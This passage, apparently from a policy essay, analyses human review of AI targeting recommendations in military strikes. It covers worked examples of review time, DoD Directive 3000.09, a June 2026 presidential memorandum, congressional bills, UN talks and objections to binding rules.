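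The other target is a warehouse that the headquarters plans to strike in two days. Even if a new satellite image takes 24 hours to arrive and an analyst needs two hours to study it, 22 hours remain.

| | Rocket launcher, ten minutes | Warehouse, two days |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute legal review | Takes all the spare time | Makes almost no difference |
| Non-AI source | Feasible if a drone is already watching | Feasible even if the image takes a day |
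| Likely cost | Some launchers escape | A few staff hours |
| Likely way to evade the rule | Staff call every case an emergency | Staff reuse an old image |

To see how the rule affects strikes on mobile launchers, suppose the software flags 100 trucks, 90 of them launchers and 10 civilian. A drone is in position to film 63 of the launchers and 7 of the civilian trucks. Its video reveals 80 percent of the mistakes among the trucks it films, and no launcher is mistaken for a civilian truck. Without the rule, the military hits all 100 trucks. With it, the military hits 63 launchers and one or two civilian trucks, and 27 launchers escape because no drone was available.

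Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 27 launchers do next. The commander has a strong case for an exception if each is about to fire at a town, but if they're empty and heading for a garage, he can probably find some of them again. A sensible rule would therefore allow an exception for a launcher that is about to fire and require the commander to record his reason. Auditors could then check how often he made exceptions.

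For the warehouse, the source check takes little effort, but the five-minute minimum is far too short. An hour would be reasonable, along with an image from the last few days. But having two days doesn't guarantee an hour of review. If the warehouse is one of 500 targets due at the same time, and four lawyers each work eight hours a day, they have less than eight minutes per target on average. The headquarters would also need to cap the number of targets or add lawyers.

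### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

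The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt.

The phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A 2018 US government paper defended the vagueness, calling "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. That is fair, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a plan to bomb a warehouse need different rules. But a lawyer who thinks 30 seconds is too short for a review can find little support in the phrase.

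A larger gap is that decision-support systems don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the person who formally decides approves everything in seconds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI, although the ordinary rules of engagement still constrain its use. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead of starting again, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

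### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system can meet that requirement and still send a commander far more targets than he can check.

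Yearly reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this fast. They could also weaken the directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without a vote. NOTUS reports that Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input. Trump's order explains why they want the main requirements in law, though it doesn't prove them right.

According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the memorandum makes commanders at every level accountable for keeping AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance. These obligations matter for civil liberties but don't protect the review of targets. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC is unconvinced even on civil liberties and accuses the administration of paying "lip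 service" to them.

The memorandum also requires contracts to stop software suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Axios reports that earlier in 2026, the use of AI in the Venezuelan raid had caused tension between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A military can't safely depend on software that a supplier may switch off in a battle. But the contract rules make it harder for a company to object to how the military uses its product, so any effective objection has to come from inside the government.

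### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers have tried to put safeguards into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June. Most of its language on AI follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. The draft also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

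The Senate committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements to it. According to the Arms Control Association, people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. At the same time, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

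The records would help investigators work out why software chose a target, but they might not show how long an officer examined it, what information he opened or how many other targets he refused. Congress could fix this at little expense by requiring the software to log the reviewer's actions as well as its own. The rules should also specify how much time an officer must have to intervene, because he can't use a stop button during an attack that lasts two seconds.

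The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress adopted both, the tests could easily become a formality.

The Senate committee would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon, but would still allow software to assess a warning or recommend a response. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, introduced on 2 June, would cover an earlier step by banning AI from nuclear targeting. Planners prepare most nuclear targets long in advance, so speed is a weak reason to use AI for targeting. However, her ban could leave errors in the target files that software would have found.

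The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead have the Pentagon set or revise rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. These include tools for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The rules would cover software such as Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He thinks a traditional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have such different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

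The House committee's language closes the gap in the directive's coverage, but it leaves the content of the new rules to the Pentagon, which could write another undefined phrase into them.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican. Besides its rule on non-AI sources, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. Read plainly, the "or" means that a person who watches 40 drones and could stop any of them would satisfy the bill without approving a single attack. The bill would exempt missile defence, which is reasonable because there are only seconds to respond.

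| Measure | Main safeguard | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Means to intervene, records, incident repository, ban on AI nuclear launch decisions | In the committee's draft; final text unpublished |
| House committee language | Rules for planning and targeting software | In the committee's version; final text unpublished |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Human oversight, and non-AI sources for five years | Introduced |
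| Gillibrand bill | No AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced, but its ban is not in the Senate committee text |

As the Arms Control Association, Air & Space Forces Magazine and Axios describe them, these measures depend on records, human authority and second sources, and none sets a minimum review time or a cap on targets per reviewer.

The defence bill then became part of the dispute over the Iran war. Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith had introduced the House version, *H. R. 8800* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in May. In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the administration's handling of the war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). A week later, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212. Smith, by then arguing against it, said that supporting anything on defence meant "de facto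 supporting this war" (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to keep strong protections in the final bill. By 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought the bill was ready to pass if he could attach it to a larger package. According to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026), senators still had not released the text on the morning of 7 December, and House Republicans preferred to consider the bill separately the following week. Without the text, it was not yet known whether any of the AI provisions had survived.

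### International proposals

Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium, which would remove the risk of rushed approval of AI recommendations because there would be none to approve. Its drawbacks depend on what it covers. If it covered only software that nominates people to kill, armies could still use AI to find schools and hospitals in old target files, but a moratorium on every AI tool connected with targeting would end that protective use too.

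A moratorium also needs an end condition, or governments will decide for themselves when it is over. The condition could require independent tests showing that reviewers catch a stated share of the software's mistakes. That would at least give armies a reason to measure how well their own reviewers do.

The main United Nations talks concern autonomous weapons. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments asked the group to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts have included human judgement and control suited to the context, and limits on the kinds of targets and on the area and duration of an attack. Most of these measures are limits set in advance, which suit systems that act too fast for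 anyone to approve each shot.

The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its subject also excludes a commander who approves AI recommendations in seconds, because a person still makes each decision. In 2024 the UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems fit better there, but that process is much further from producing binding rules.

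Review time would be hard to include in a treaty because inspectors can't watch a foreign headquarters work. Governments could more easily exchange their rules, publish error rates or agree to report serious incidents. A government might publish a false error rate, but it would face questions about that figure if journalists later found that it had destroyed schools.

### Objections to binding rules

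Military critics worry about losing an advantage. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight", but that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities. He expects the restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves. This is a problem for any rule Congress bases on the weaknesses of today's software.

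One answer is the five-year limit on the non-AI source rule, after which Congress would have to decide whether to renew the rule, with five years of results to consult. Tying the rule to performance would be better still, so that a system proven reliable for one kind of target could get a lighter check for that kind only.

Exempting urgent targets would also make the safeguard less burdensome, but it might exempt too many strikes. On one night of the Iran war, about 70 percent of the targets may have been dynamic, meaning they turned up during the operation. If so, a rule that covered only deliberate targets would not have applied to most of that night's targets. An exception for imminent threats would be much narrower than one for all dynamic targets.

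Another objection is that American rules won't bind China or Russia. Like the earlier argument about competition, this matters most when each side is hunting the other's missile launchers, because a five-minute check could put a side at a serious disadvantage. It matters very little when the target is a fixed building. Some checks also protect the side that performs them, since a crew that verifies a target is less likely to shoot down its own aircraft.

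Critics of the human-judgment rules point out that a rule can require a human and still leave that person no time to think. Defenders can reply that any fixed number of minutes would be wrong for most targets, too long for a missile and too short for a school. Both are right, and a military could satisfy both by setting different minimum review times for different classes of target.

A rule on human review could also require a test result instead of a minimum review time. Suppose each reviewer had to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors with a busy day's workload. Someone who catches 90 percent of errors would pass about 96 percent of the time, and someone who catches half would pass less than 1 percent of the time. If most reviewers failed, the commander would have to give them fewer targets, better files or more time, and repeat the test.
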